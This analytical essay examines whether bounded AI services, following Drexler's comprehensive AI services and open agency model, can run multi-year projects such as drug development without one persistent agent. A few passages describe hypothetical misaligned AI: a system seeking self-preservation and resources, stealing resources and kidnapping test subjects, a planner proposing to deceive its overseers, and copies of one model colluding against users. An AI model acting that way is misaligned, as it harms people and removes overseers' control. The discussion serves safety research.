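# Can Bounded AI Services Carry Out Long Projects Without One Persistent Agent?

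## The question and its terms

Comprehensive AI services (CAIS) is a model of advanced AI that the engineer K. Eric Drexler set out in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. In this model, general AI capability comes from a large and growing set of separate services. Each does a particular kind of task, and some build new services. Drexler proposed the model as an alternative to an older picture, common in writing on AI risk, in which advanced AI is a single system that makes its own plans and pursues its own goals. The two pictures differ most clearly over long projects, meaning work that takes people months or years and whose later steps nobody can specify at the start. In the older picture, AI could do such work only as one system that keeps its goals throughout. Drexler argues that the work breaks into bounded tasks, which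 AI services carry out under plans that people choose and revise.

Developing a drug usually takes ten years or more. Researchers pick a biological target, such as a protein that seems to drive a disease, search for a compound that acts on it, test the compound in animals and then in people, where most candidates fail, and submit the results to a regulator. This looks like a job for one mind because it requires a long memory. A faint sign of liver damage in an animal study in year two may explain a puzzling trial result in year eight, but only if someone connects them.

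A large software system, such as the one that runs a bank's accounts, can take hundreds of programmers several years. Here the need for consistency favors a single mind, because thousands of design decisions constrain each other. A programmer who doesn't know why an odd-looking check is in the code may delete it, and three months later payments in some rarely used currency start to fail.

Running a company has no specification and no end date. A promise to a supplier in March limits what the firm can do in September, a price cut changes whom it needs to hire, and most weeks bring a problem that is in nobody's job description. Somebody has to take responsibility for these problems, and boards usually want that to be one person they can hold accountable.

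In practice, no single person carries out any of these projects from start to finish. Staff turn over during a drug program, and chief executives leave. But at any moment, some of the people involved have been there for a while. The dispute is about whether AI systems can do the same work when none of them has been involved for long.

### Sessions, context windows and scaffolds

The way current AI systems work has made the dispute concrete. A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, one small piece at a time. Developers train it by adjusting billions of numbers, its parameters, until it predicts a huge body of writing well, and then train it further to follow instructions and use tools. After that the parameters normally stay fixed, so a model that spends a day debugging a bank's software does not, by itself, retain anything about that bank.

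A session is one run of a model from a fresh start to its end. During a session, the model works from its training and whatever is in its context window. The window is the limited amount of text the model can take into account at once, including instructions, documents, its own earlier output, and results from tools. Current windows can hold several long novels, but the paperwork of a drug program would overflow them many times over. When the session ends, the window's contents are lost unless they have been saved.

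The scaffold is the ordinary software around a model that starts sessions, supplies tools and stores records. It can make a series of sessions look to the user like one assistant working continuously for days. When the context window fills up, the scaffold has the model summarize its work so far, clears the window, and starts a new run from the summary.

Drexler wrote before any of this was in common use, and he had in mind services more specialized than a language model, but his work already contained the general idea. He lists continuity of existence as necessary for organisms but optional for AI systems, which people can start on demand.

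### Bounded services and unified agents

A bounded service is an AI system that receives a specified task, with limits on time, budget and permitted actions, and stops when the task ends. In a summary of Drexler's report, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah (2019) describes this as bounded results from bounded resources in bounded time. The bounds limit the task but not the system's knowledge. Drexler's standard example is translation. A system that translates a chemistry textbook well has to know chemistry, and a superhuman translator might know more about the world than any person, but its task still ends when it returns the translation.

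A bounded service can still be an agent. In a 2018 talk, also called *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler said that many services are agents in the sense that they plan and act towards a goal, and gave self-driving cars as an example. But a bounded service has no goal that lasts beyond its task.

A unified agent is a single AI system that plans and acts by itself to reach goals it keeps over time. In the company example, a service might get last year's sales figures on Monday and be told to draft some pricing plans by Friday, on a fixed computing budget and without contacting customers. A unified agent would run the company. It would decide for itself that prices are this month's problem, change them, watch what happened, and move on to hiring.

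The difference matters mostly for safety. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), to which Drexler was responding, argued that a system with open-ended goals would have reason to preserve itself and gather resources, since both help with nearly any goal. Drexler quotes an example from the researcher Nate Soares, in which a system told to cure cancer might steal resources and kidnap test subjects. Drexler answers that nobody needs to assign "cure cancer" as a single task. Biomedical research already consists of different jobs, from running experiments to allocating money, and the law requires people to oversee many of them. If a whole drug program can be divided this way, people would give up little by choosing the safer design. If the program needs one system that holds the goal for ten years, they will face a trade-off between the safer design and some of the most valuable work AI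 could do.

### Drexler's claim of "no compelling value"

Section 12 of the report is titled "AGI agents offer no compelling value." Drexler uses "AGI (artificial general intelligence) agent" to mean a self-directed system of general ability that also improves itself. He expects curiosity and long-standing ambition to draw people towards building such agents anyway, but he claims that the stronger motives (military competition, economic competition and improving human welfare) do not in themselves require them.

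Drexler disputes two arguments that such agents are more or less unavoidable. One is that self-improving AI would turn into them almost by itself. He replies that AI improves through research and development, which consists of technical tasks such as devising training methods and designing chips, and that automating those tasks can speed up progress without any system rewriting itself.

The other reason is that AGI agents could do valuable things that nothing else could. Drexler replies that people value an AI system for the concrete services it delivers, and no single service requires every ability at once. Meeting new demands does require a general way of building new services, but that is itself a set of tasks: finding out what the client wants, then designing, testing, deploying and upgrading. He concludes that a collection of services that includes building new ones could meet any demand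 an agent could, and that combining everything in one self-directed system would add risk and difficulty for no clear gain.

The argument about self-improvement is mostly irrelevant to long projects, because a persistent agent need not rewrite itself. A language model with fixed parameters would be one if its scaffold kept it running for a year and it pursued one goal throughout. The argument about value is relevant, but it considers services one at a time, and so gives reason to think only that there could be a service for each task. A drug program also needs someone to decide which tasks to do and in what order, and to notice when the plan has gone wrong.

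Drexler argues that coordination is one more service and that the large choices stay with people, since a system that can make excellent decisions could offer excellent options instead. In his later open agency model, some systems propose plans, others criticize them, and bounded agents carry out what gets chosen. He may well be right that coordination can be a service, but in 2019 this was a claim about organizations that nobody had built, and long projects depend heavily on coordination over years. The question matters little for a translation or an afternoon's coding, since one session can hold the whole job. If persistent agents have some value that services lack, it would probably show up in work that takes years. *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, a reader's guide to his work, lists topics he says little about, including the circumstances in which people would want agents.

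Drexler's later essay *Framework for a Hypercapable World* goes further than section 12. He writes there that neither grand nor narrow endeavors require free-running agents with open-ended objectives, and his example is that human-built spacecraft reach the Moon although no unified agent controls the whole effort. This is evidence that a long project doesn't need one mind in charge of everything. But the people who built those spacecraft remembered their work from one day to the next, and many of them badly wanted to get to the Moon, so the example leaves open whether workers who start each day with no memory and no stake in the outcome could have done it.

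Shah was sceptical of the claim from the start. He thought deep learning had shown that a system trained end to end (on the whole task, without hand-designed parts) beats a structured one, as had happened in computer vision and language processing. He therefore expected services to arrive first and a single agent to outperform them at most tasks once someone could build one. That evidence is only suggestive here, because end-to-end training needs a great many graded attempts, and a long project such as a drug program can't be repeated that often. Later events have partly supported Shah. One general language model now translates, summarizes and writes code, which in 2019 were mostly done by separate systems, though this is much weaker than having one agent carry out a whole project.

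### What "one system" can mean

People who say that a long project needs one AI system may have any of these in mind:

- The same model. One set of parameters does all the work. A thousand sessions can run on the same model at the same moment and share nothing except their training. A project can also change models halfway, with the new model picking up the old one's records.
- A continuous run with memory. What the system learned in year two is still available to it in year eight. Given how scaffolds work, this is already a matter of degree, because a "continuous" run that lives on its own summaries depends on written records too. What matters is how much the summaries lose.
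- A goal held inside the system. The system goes on pursuing an aim without anyone restating it. The alternative is that the aim sits in a contract or a planning document, or with the people in charge, and each session gets the part it needs.

A project may need one of these without the others. The bank's software project probably needs a long memory of why the code is the way it is, but a specification can state its purpose. A company needs a steady aim through many changes of staff, and a charter and a board might be enough to maintain it. In drug development, an internal goal could be a drawback, because most candidates fail and a system intent on its own candidate's success would be a poor judge of when to stop.

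Moving the goal out of the system does not make it harmless. In the discussion under Shah's summary, Wei Dai asked why a bounded planning service, asked to plan a cure for cancer, could not return a plan that involves deceiving the people who might stop it. Shah agreed that it could, and said the dangerous subgoals would then be "one level up", in the plan, after the service that wrote it had finished. He thought this was probably easier to deal with, since a plan is easier to inspect than the inside of a model, but admitted he couldn't really say why.

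### What would count for each side

In this report, bounded services count as able to carry out a long project if separate sessions, together with human choices and a handover record, complete it about as well as a persistent agent would, at similar cost. The handover record is the notes, code, tests and logs that one session leaves for the next. Bounded services fall short if the work succeeds only when one system holds the goal throughout.

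The cost has to include the computing used to re-read records and, above all, people's hours. If a manager spends every day explaining the project afresh to new sessions, the manager is the persistent agent and the services are only helping. The word "similar" also matters because of competition. The blogger Scott Alexander, in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019), reasoned that if AI that hands its plans to people for approval is less effective than an agent that acts alone, there will eventually be pressure to build the agent. He noted that Drexler disagrees and said he didn't understand why. Drexler's reason, in section 27 of the report, is that strategy rewards quality more than speed, so leaders lose little by choosing from good options themselves. The two can't both be right about, say, a company that runs well on services but at twice a rival's cost. That result would show that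 services can do the work, but it would leave plenty of compelling value for an agent to capture.

A clean test would run the same project twice on the same model, once with fresh sessions and once with a persistent agent. Researchers are unlikely to do this for a project as long as a ten-year drug program, so some of the evidence comes from shorter work, where they can measure a system's time horizon (roughly, the length of task it can manage). The rest comes from studies of individual things a long project needs, such as dividing the work or catching errors.

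Read strictly, Drexler's account of services makes his claim close to true by definition. He concedes that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents. He also says that the "comprehensive" in comprehensive AI services is effectively equivalent to the "general" in AGI, so anyone who thinks an agent could provide something beyond them has either misunderstood the model or rejected it. The problem came up in Alexander's Slate Star Codex review, over planning in areas with few past examples, such as defense against a nuclear attack. Drexler agreed that such planning may take broad world models and learning on the fly, but still called the result a service. By the same reasoning, a system that ran a company for ten years could count as a service. Its task would be "run the company", its time limit ten years, and its budget whatever the company earns, but these limits would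 not constrain it.

So the label has to be fixed before the result comes in. One workable check is to stop the system at an arbitrary moment, delete everything except the records, and start a fresh session, perhaps on a different model. If the project carries on about as well as before, it never depended on that particular run. If it stalls, or the fresh session can't work out from the records what the work was for, the project needed something that was inside the stopped system. This check doesn't establish who chooses the work, however. A system that sets its own tasks month after month, with no person approving them, is a unified agent even if its notes let a fresh copy take over.

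## How bounded services would run a project that lasts years

If no single AI system runs a drug program, something still has to turn "find a treatment for this disease" into next week's experiments. Drexler suggests a planning loop in which AI systems propose plans, other systems criticize them, people choose one, and agents with limited tasks carry it out in small steps. The plan changes as results come in. Most of these pieces are in his 2019 report. He combined them in a short February 2023 essay, *The Open Agency Model*, and a month later *Role Architectures* explained how language models could fill the roles.

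### The planning loop

Drexler's 2019 report gives two examples of the loop. The more detailed one is design engineering, for which he splits an AI design system into separate functions. A conversational front end turns a client's words, sketches and references to older designs into an informal description. A second component turns this into technical specifications through repeated exchanges with the client about objectives and constraints. The core of the system then generates candidate designs, simulates them, scores them against the specifications and repeats the process. New designs go into a shared library for later projects to build on, and experience with the finished products informs future work.

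Drexler argues that one agent that had learned engineering would have to do all the same things internally, even if it looked simpler, because "hiding requirements in a black box does not make them go away." He adds that human engineers already organize design in the same general way, and that consulting people needn't slow design down, because finding out what they want is part of it.

A design job has an end, but biomedical research is more open-ended. Drexler's division of it into separate jobs is closer to a list of participants than a sequence of steps. The list includes scientists, research managers, patients and doctors, as well as the regulators, legislatures and citizens' groups that oversee the work. He expects AI to take over the technical and managerial tasks a few at a time. AI could also help the overseers, for instance by describing each proposal in terms of its likely consequences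 for people.

*The Open Agency Model* adds the order of the steps. People write the goal as a prompt, which they can rewrite, and each step passes written output to the next.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | Who decides | Where a session ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set the goal | What the sponsor wants, with a budget and limits | A written goal | People | When people accept the wording |
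| Propose | The goal and the evidence so far | Several rival plans | Nobody yet | When it delivers its plan |
| Criticize and compare | The plans and the evidence | Lists of flaws, a comparison | Nobody yet | When it delivers its critique |
| Choose | Plans and critiques | One plan with a budget and schedule | People, with AI advisers | When it has answered the question |
| Act | One task, with its own budget and permissions | A result and a log | The agent, within its limits | On completion, or when time or money runs out |
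| Monitor | Results, spending, dates | A report | People, if the report calls for action | When it files the report |
| Revise | The plan, the reports, new evidence | An amended plan or a call for new proposals | People | When it delivers the amendment |

The last column is an inference. *Role Architectures* describes each task in a series as an independent trial by a model with fixed parameters, so a session naturally ends when the model hands over its document.

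Drexler recommends the loop for work that needs many skills coordinated over time, such as developing a drug. He accepts that one agent may be the efficient choice for tasks that individual people do with fast decisions, such as playing a board game or driving a car. He notes that people already use a small version of the loop when they ask a chatbot for travel options, pick one and let software make the reservations, and he claims that the loop scales to larger projects.

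### A drug program in the loop

Suppose a company wants a drug for pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that gradually scars the lungs. Its research committee sets a written goal of getting a daily pill that slows the scarring ready for its first human trial within five years, for at most $40 million.

The program must first choose a biological target. Five sessions each get the goal, the published research and the company's own data, and each returns one candidate protein with a plan for the next eighteen months. Other sessions then look for flaws in the plans. One looks for signs that a protein matters in mice but not in people, another checks whether competitors hold the patents, and another checks what else the protein does in the body. A final session compares the remaining plans. The committee picks two targets and gives each $3 million and a deadline. All of this could take a few days, and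 each session can end once it has written its document.

Finding a compound is mostly the "act" step. A session gets a task such as "order these forty variants from the contract laboratory and spend no more than $90,000", places the order and ends. The laboratory then needs six weeks, during which no model has to run. The scaffold keeps the due date and starts an analysis session when the data file arrives. Much of any drug program is waiting of this kind, which suits bounded services well. The program is long mainly because of the gaps between pieces of work, and many of those pieces are quite short.

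Meanwhile a monitoring session compares results with the plan each week. After three rounds it reports that spending is on schedule but that the compounds for one target have stopped improving. The committee can ask for new proposals, such as dropping that target, changing to a different family of chemicals or paying for three more months, and people again choose among them.

An outside committee on animal care normally has to approve the protocol for animal tests. How the project responds to the results depends heavily on what people wrote into the plan. If, under the plan, monitors raise an alarm only when a liver marker triples, and it doubles in one study, they log the result and the program moves on.

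Human trials change the pace of the loop. In the United States, a company has to file an application with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and wait up to thirty days for objections, and an ethics board has to approve the trial. Phase 1 usually gives the drug to a few dozen volunteers, mainly to check safety. Phase 2 looks for a useful dose and signs of benefit in perhaps a few hundred patients, and phase 3 tests the benefit properly in a larger group. Bounded services can do many tasks during these trials, such as matching patients to the entry criteria, chasing missing forms and drafting safety reports, but doctors treat the patients, patients decide whether to take part, and regulators judge the results.

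The "revise" step also mostly stops during a phase 3 trial. The company fixes its measure of success and its analysis beforehand and has to justify any amendment, because changing the measure after looking at the data could let it present a chance result as a real effect. In many large trials, only an independent monitoring committee sees the interim results by treatment group, and it can recommend stopping early. So the loop might run every few weeks in year two and hardly at all in year eight. The most expensive years of drug development are the ones with the least replanning, which should probably surprise people who think of a long project as continuous replanning by one mind.

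### Comparison with stage gates

Drug companies already run projects in a way that resembles the loop, using stage gates. A stage gate is a point where a project halts until a committee has reviewed the evidence and decided whether to fund the next stage. Companies typically place gates at the choice of target, the choice of a compound, the first human dose and the end of each trial phase. At each gate, the project team presents its case, and the committee approves the project, stops it or asks for more work. Once approved, the team works within its budget until the next gate. Drug companies therefore already separate planning, choosing and acting, as Drexler proposes, and find this useful for reasons unrelated to AI.

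The loop would return to its plan far more often than a program with stage gates, which may meet only half a dozen gates in ten years. A gate committee usually hears one plan from one team, whose members may have staked years of their careers on it. In the loop, the committee would see rival plans, with critiques from systems that had no part in writing them. That seems like an improvement if the critiques are good.

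The other difference, which counts against Drexler, is that a human project team stays in place between gates. Its members remember which assay gives false readings when the room is warm and why they gave up on last spring's idea, and they pass very little of this on to the committee. Stage gates are good evidence that a long project can separate choosing from doing, but not that the doing can go on for eighteen months without a lasting team. Direct evidence is some way off, since capable language models haven't existed for as long as a drug program takes. *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI* describes his account of AI systems as neither a straight prediction nor quite a prescription. On that reading, he is describing an option, and how well it would work remains open.

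### Writing a long plan in a short session

This arrangement depends on the observation in *Role Architectures* that "proposing long-term plans can be a short-term episodic task." An episodic task, in Drexler's usage, is work done in one session. *The Platform*, a post in his Substack newsletter *AI Prospects*, makes the same point about plans that would span decades and mobilize vast resources, which still take only a bounded effort to generate. Drexler argues that competition favors models that produce such plans quickly and cheaply, and that people will examine and compare the plans and throw most of them away, as they do with generated images.

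A plan can cover much more time than it takes to write. An architect, for example, can finish the drawings for a building that will stand for a century. A system can therefore plan ten years ahead without having a ten-year goal of its own, contrary to one argument for persistent agents.

The planning loop also partly answers a more recent argument. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026), a working paper, observes that solving a problem requires plans and sub-goals as well as an understanding of the goal, and that a user may find it difficult or impossible to specify all of these in advance, especially under uncertainty. Agency in AI lets the user hand over just the end goal, but so does a planning loop. The proposing sessions supply the sub-goals and, unlike with an agent, somebody approves them before anything happens. The loop seems able to produce the sub-goals, though whether approval is worth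 the time it takes is a separate question.

No planner, however good, can specify the later steps of a long project at the start. A chess program searches again after every move because the right reply depends on what the opponent did. Similarly, a ten-year drug development plan written in one afternoon is a decent guide to the first year and mostly guesswork after that. The important planning happens in the revisions, and the sessions that make them weren't running when the original plan was written.

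In year one of the lung drug project, the critics had two objections to chemical family A. Published work shows that similar compounds sometimes disturb the heart's rhythm, and a chemist at the contract laboratory had mentioned that samples of family A break down in storage. The committee chose family B, and the approved plan lists family B and the tests to run on it. In year three family B stalls, and a new session is given the plan, the results and the literature and asked to propose a way forward. It will probably find the heart problem again in the literature. But the storage problem was recorded only in a critique of a rejected plan. If the scaffold deleted the rejected plans and their critiques, the session may well recommend family A, and the company would then spend six months rediscovering the storage problem.

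A later session can rebuild a lost reason for a decision if it follows from public knowledge or data on file, but not if it came from a conversation or an unrecorded failure. When rebuilding is possible, it may take less work than keeping careful notes. Drexler treats throwing away most proposals as routine. This is harmless when the proposals are images, but in a long project the rejected plans contain the reasons against the alternatives.

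Drexler has two partial answers. In a footnote to *The Open Agency Model*, he calls poorly explained plans good candidates for rejection. If committees do reject such plans, the plans that survive will come with reasons. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, published in AI Prospects in January 2025, he writes that sensible plans always include plans for revising them. The plan for family B could have included the line "if this stalls by month thirty, reconsider A, but solve the storage problem first". Both answers help only with reasons that someone recognized at the time, not with things that seemed too minor to write down.

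In practice, the most likely safeguard is that a committee member remembers the storage problem. The loop includes people by design, so this fits, but it means that a few people supply the long-term memory, and their hours should be counted in the loop's cost. A fresh session does have one advantage, which is that it can recommend dropping family B without the pride that might hold back a long-serving team.

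### One model in every role

One very capable model could fill every AI role in the table, with a different prompt for each. Drexler warns that "division of labor does not imply division of competence," because the architecture describes roles and relationships, not the systems that fill them.

The 2019 report gave many readers a different impression. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum written more than four years later, says its author understood the report to mean that developers would train a separate model from scratch for each task in the economy. The post acknowledges that Drexler may not have meant this, but criticizes the report for neglecting foundation models, large general models that developers adapt to many uses.

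*Role Architectures* also responds to Shah's point that systems trained end to end beat structured ones. Drexler accepts this for machine learning, where simple architectures have repeatedly won, but denies that it carries over to how people apply the trained models. A general model is valuable because it can do many different tasks, so having one doesn't mean giving it one enormous prompt. He also argues that extra roles are inexpensive, since a new role may need only a new prompt and a second opinion takes computing time instead of a salary. He suggests that if one model could do the entire job, it could also help design the roles and then fill them.

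Separating the sessions helps even when they all run the same model, partly because they have different permissions. A session that proposes a $3 million plan has no access to the bank account, and the session that orders compounds can't change the plan. The sessions also see different information. A critic that receives only the plan, without the reasoning that led to it, is less likely to be swayed toward agreement than a session reviewing its own work. Separation also keeps the stakes of any one output small, which matters because Drexler wants the arrangement to work with models that usually do roughly what people want but occasionally make serious mistakes.

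Drexler also claims that separation makes plans readable. A commenter under *The Open Agency Model* objected that a sensibly built single agent would write out its plans too, and that written plans are not enough in either case without some way to inspect the model itself. The commenter is right that a single agent can also write out its plans, but those plans don't have to contain as much, because the agent can write one thing and act on something else in its context window. In the loop, the session that acts has only the document to go on, so a plan that leaves out an important step will tend to fail in a way people notice. A plan could still have a hidden purpose, and Drexler himself says that people can interpret plans only "with caveats".

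Using one model in every role also weakens part of Drexler's own safety case. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* lists similarity, such as shared histories and objectives, among the conditions that make it easier for AI systems to collude against the people using them. Copies of one model with different prompts are about as similar as systems get, and even without colluding they will tend to miss the same things. Another of Drexler's protections is that fixed models treat each problem as a fresh one-off decision, with no history. A project that lasts years can't work entirely that way, because its sessions have to read what earlier sessions wrote. He advises keeping stored memory readable enough to audit. The cheapest version of the loop, one model with a long shared record, gives up some of the protection that he uses to argue for the loop. A company could get much of it back by buying its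 critics from a different developer.

### What Drexler has said since

Drexler reassessed the 2019 report in July 2023. He thought its abstract model still fitted well, although he had not foreseen how many services a single language model could provide. He admitted that this significantly weakened his argument that a general agent would be more complex to build than a set of services, though he didn't think it settled the matter. He still knew of no persuasive argument that general agents would be worth more, though language models had brought them closer. He also predicted that the services people talk to would become functionally equivalent to aligned general agents. This concedes quite a lot, because a user might be unable to tell a well-run loop from the unified agent it is supposed to replace.

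*AI Safety Without Trusting AI* restated the loop in 2025 as four jobs: proposing, choosing, executing and overseeing. The main change was to emphasize competition. Models compete to write the best proposals and critiques, advisers compete to point out problems to the people choosing, and agents compete to deliver on budget and on schedule.

He then turned to orchestration, in which one AI model decides which others to call and combines what they return. In AI Prospects' *Orchestrating Intelligence*, from June 2025, he argues that even generality is becoming a specialized role. Large models would interpret the request and keep track of the context, and smaller expert models would do most of the detailed work. He supports this partly by assuming that training compute grows with the square of a model's size, so the compute for one model with 500 billion parameters could train a hundred models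 with 50 billion each. He admits that the overhead of coordinating specialists had so far cancelled much of the gain, but he expects it to fall as AI takes over the coordinating.

His example is close to the drug program. Biomni, from a group at Stanford, uses a language model to direct 150 specialized biomedical tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases. It illustrates coordination across many skills well, which was the part of the 2019 argument that looked most speculative for biomedicine. But the number of tools doesn't show whether it could coordinate work over years.

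He admits that his evidence for the wider trend is thin. He says the footnote listing companies that have adopted orchestration is an unchecked summary, by Anthropic's model Claude, of a report compiled by an OpenAI tool, and he tells readers not to cite its details as facts. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, his later synthesis of the series, he writes that orchestration "has emerged as central" and that systems with many components have become dominant. Even if both statements are true, they don't show which of the two pictures of long projects is right, because a unified agent could also consist of many components, with one orchestrator directing hundreds of specialists towards its own goal for ten years.

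Drexler sees at least part of this danger. *Orchestrating Intelligence* notes that a model specialized in orchestration could direct enormous AI resources while having very little capability of its own, and he suggests limiting what such a model knows. In the lung drug program, somebody has to word the prompts, pick the critics and cut forty pages of argument to the two that the committee reads. If one orchestrator does all of that for years, the committee still makes every choice, but only from the options the orchestrator presents. Giving this job to short sessions with written briefs, like the other jobs in the table, would help. So would letting an outside critic see the plans that never reached the committee.

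## Splitting a project into bounded tasks

The planning loop works only if somebody can split a project into tasks that each end with something usable. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Herbert Simon (1962) used a story about two watchmakers to explain when this is possible.

### Simon's watchmakers

Tempus and Hora both make watches of about 1,000 parts, and phone calls keep interrupting them. Tempus builds each watch in one go, and a half-finished watch falls to pieces whenever he puts it down. Hora joins ten parts into a small unit that holds together, ten of those into a larger unit, and ten of the larger units into a watch. When the phone rings, he loses only his work on the unit he is assembling.

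Suppose each part carries a 1% chance of interruption. Tempus finishes a watch only if he adds 1,000 parts without interruption, and the chance of that is 0.99^1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. Hora has to complete 111 units per watch (100 small, 10 larger and the watch itself), but each attempt has a 90% chance of succeeding. Simon estimated that Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long. That estimate undercounts Hora's work because it assumes he places five parts per attempt, when most attempts succeed and use ten. An exact calculation gives about 2.3 million parts placed per finished watch for Tempus and about 1,170 for Hora, so the ratio is nearer 2,000.

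Hora's advantage depends heavily on the interruption rate. At one interruption per thousand parts, Tempus would take only about one and a half times as long as Hora. For an AI system, an interruption is the end of a session or a mistake that spoils the work so far. As models run longer without either, splitting work into small pieces helps less, though a ten-year project will still be far longer than any session.

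Hora's method also needs units that hold together when he puts them down. In a project, a piece of work is stable if a later session can build on it without redoing it, as with a tested function or a confirmed measurement. A half-formed idea about why the tests keep failing isn't stable, and it is lost when the session ends.

Splitting a project also works better when each piece can be checked before the whole is finished. Simon's example is a safe with ten dials, each with a hundred settings. Someone trying combinations blindly would need about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, about 500 attempts are enough. Programmers often get this kind of feedback because they can test most functions separately. Drug companies get some of it, since a laboratory test can show within days whether a compound binds its target. But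 they usually don't find out whether the target matters in human patients until phase 2, after they have made nearly all the other decisions about the drug.

Simon's more general idea is near-decomposability, which describes a system whose parts interact strongly within groups and only weakly between groups. He imagines a building with perfectly insulated outer walls, good insulation between rooms, and thin partitions that divide each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, each room settles to one temperature within hours, while the rooms take days to reach the same temperature as each other. Each room therefore behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and only its average temperature affects them in the long run, so one thermometer per room is enough.

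A project with this structure suits bounded services well. A session can work on one part with a short summary of the others, as long as someone updates the summaries now and then. Simon thought that most systems in nature and society roughly have this structure, and that departments divide an organization as walls divide a building into rooms. He noted one exception in the economy, household consumption, which is strongly connected to most industries. Many long projects also have a part that is strongly connected to most of the others.

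The story also doesn't explain how Hora designed a watch that could be assembled in groups of ten. In a new kind of project, nobody knows at the start which parts will form stable units.

### The case for one mind

Fred Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system in the 1960s, made the best-known argument against dividing up a design. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), he wrote that large programming projects have different kinds of problems from small ones because of division of labor. He cared most about conceptual integrity, meaning that a system reflects one set of design ideas throughout. He would leave out a good feature that didn't fit the rest, and he thought a design had to come from "one mind, or from a very small number of agreeing resonant minds." He still held this view in 1995. In a passage that the website Softpanorama quotes, he says that after teaching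 a software laboratory more than 20 times, he came to insist that even student teams of four have a separate architect.

Brooks knew that one mind, or a few, would take too long to build a large system, so he proposed separating architecture from implementation. The architect decides what the system does and what it leaves out, and many other people build it. This comes close to splitting the project into bounded tasks, since only the architect has to keep the whole design in mind. The architect may not have to be a single AI system, either. Several sessions of one model, all reading the same design document, may well agree with each other more than several people would. But they can still fill a gap in the document in different ways, and new gaps keep turning up during building, which makes it hard to finish the architect's work in advance.

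One reply to Brooks is that coherence can come from disagreement. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026) proposes separate planners, executors and critics, where no system can declare its own work complete and critics can veto it against criteria set beforehand. The paper compares this to company accounts, which need an outside auditor. Vetoes are probably good at keeping bad work out, but Brooks was worried about good ideas that don't belong together. Every feature of a bank system could meet its criteria, and still nobody might understand the whole.

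Steve Newman, a software engineer, raises a different objection in *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks*, a late 2025 essay in Second Thoughts. He argues that information from one task carries over into others. When Newman finishes a piece of a large program, he has the code, but he also understands the problem slightly better. He may have found a handy way to test that sort of code, or noticed a small hint that, together with twenty others, will eventually make him rethink the whole approach. He says none of this learning can happen if a separate agent does each piece and its memory is then discarded.

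Newman compares two projects of his own. Writely, which became Google Docs, took three people about four months to bring to a first release, or roughly one person-year. They could keep the whole system in their heads, and they fixed problems as they came up. Scalyr, which analyzed huge volumes of log data, took about 100 person-years over a decade. Its engineers had to look at a month of operational failures and find one change that would eliminate a whole category of them. When the largest customer left, the company spent months choosing a new direction and settled on something that had been a minor detail of the original product. Newman thinks he could not have done any of this in 2005.

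Newman's argument is strongest on hints that seem too small to write down. It is weaker on the monthly failures, because a fresh session can read every report from the past three years in an afternoon, which no engineer would do. The session would still lack a sense of which fixes are safe in that particular system, and the next section discusses how much of that can go into notes. Newman's essay ends with a forecast that starts from AI systems succeeding half the time at two-hour tasks. Newer models do much better than that, but his argument about learning doesn't depend on the forecast. The argument may also apply less in some fields. A commenter who does research on language models replied that projects in that field usually last three or four months, and that even the few large ones are "highly decomposable."

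### What gets lost at the joints

An interface is an agreement about what passes between two pieces of work. Suppose one session writes the part of the bank's software that takes payments and another writes the ledger, and nobody has specified the unit for amounts. The payment session may send amounts as whole numbers of hundredths, which works for dollars. The ledger session may have read that the Kuwaiti dinar divides into thousandths, and so treat dinar amounts as thousandths. Each piece passes its own tests, but the ledger records dinar payments at a tenth of their value. One programmer writing both pieces would probably have noticed the mismatch. A better specification would also have prevented it, but only if its writer knew to state the unit.

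Other choices depend on each other so much that no specification can separate them. When a chemist adds a greasy group to a molecule to make it bind its target better, the molecule usually dissolves less well in water, and the body may absorb less of it. If one session improved binding and another improved solubility, each would keep undoing the other's work. Both goals have to go to someone who can trade one off against the other.

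Researchers running several coding agents on one codebase are now encountering both problems. *Claim Plane* (Nikolaev, 2026) describes agents whose changes are each correct alone but clash when combined, agents that go beyond their assigned work, and agents that rely on facts another agent has since changed. Nikolaev has agents declare what they intend to change before they write anything. In a small trial, all six pairs of tasks passed under fixed declarations, but only because the system made the agents take turns. A looser version let half the pairs run in parallel. Nikolaev acknowledges that six pairs are too few to support a comparison. Bounded services lose little by taking turns, since they must be separate but need not run at the same time.

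The problem looks quite tractable when someone does know the interfaces. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) describes a planner that gives agents non-overlapping parts of the code and merges the work that others depend on first. On its benchmark, clean integration rose from one case in nine to all nine. In a harder test, a shared interface changed partway through, and agents on the strongest models went from always failing to always succeeding. The gain came from how the planner allocated the work, and it held across the models tested. But people had listed by hand which parts of the code each task would touch. The paper lists two open problems, working this out automatically and replanning as the work changes, and a long project needs both.

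*Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) starts from the same difficulty. Its baseline for the best possible result is a single agent that receives every requirement at once. The paper calls this arrangement impractical at scale because someone would have to collect every programmer's request before any work began. Knowing every requirement helps, but even a unified agent would have trouble learning them all in a large organization.

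In section 38 of his 2019 report, Drexler answers the case for one mind by arguing that the most capable systems in the world today are organizations of specialists. No individual could run a chemical company alone, and merging the daily work of its chemists, accountants, engineers and sales staff would gain little, because each group's knowledge depends very little on the others'. He adds that the knowledge needed to manage across these tasks has only limited overlap with the knowledge needed to do them.

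This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a large task needs one large mind to do all of it, but a weaker answer to Brooks, who also wanted specialists but with one person in charge of the design. Drexler and Newman's real disagreement is about management. At Scalyr, deciding what the company should become required someone who knew that a minor technical feature was unusually fast and cheap, and saw that customers might pay for it. If that is typical, the coordinating tasks need much of what the specialists know. Human organizations manage this partly because specialists stay for years and get promoted into management. AI sessions that end after each task would need some substitute for that.

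### A million one-step tasks

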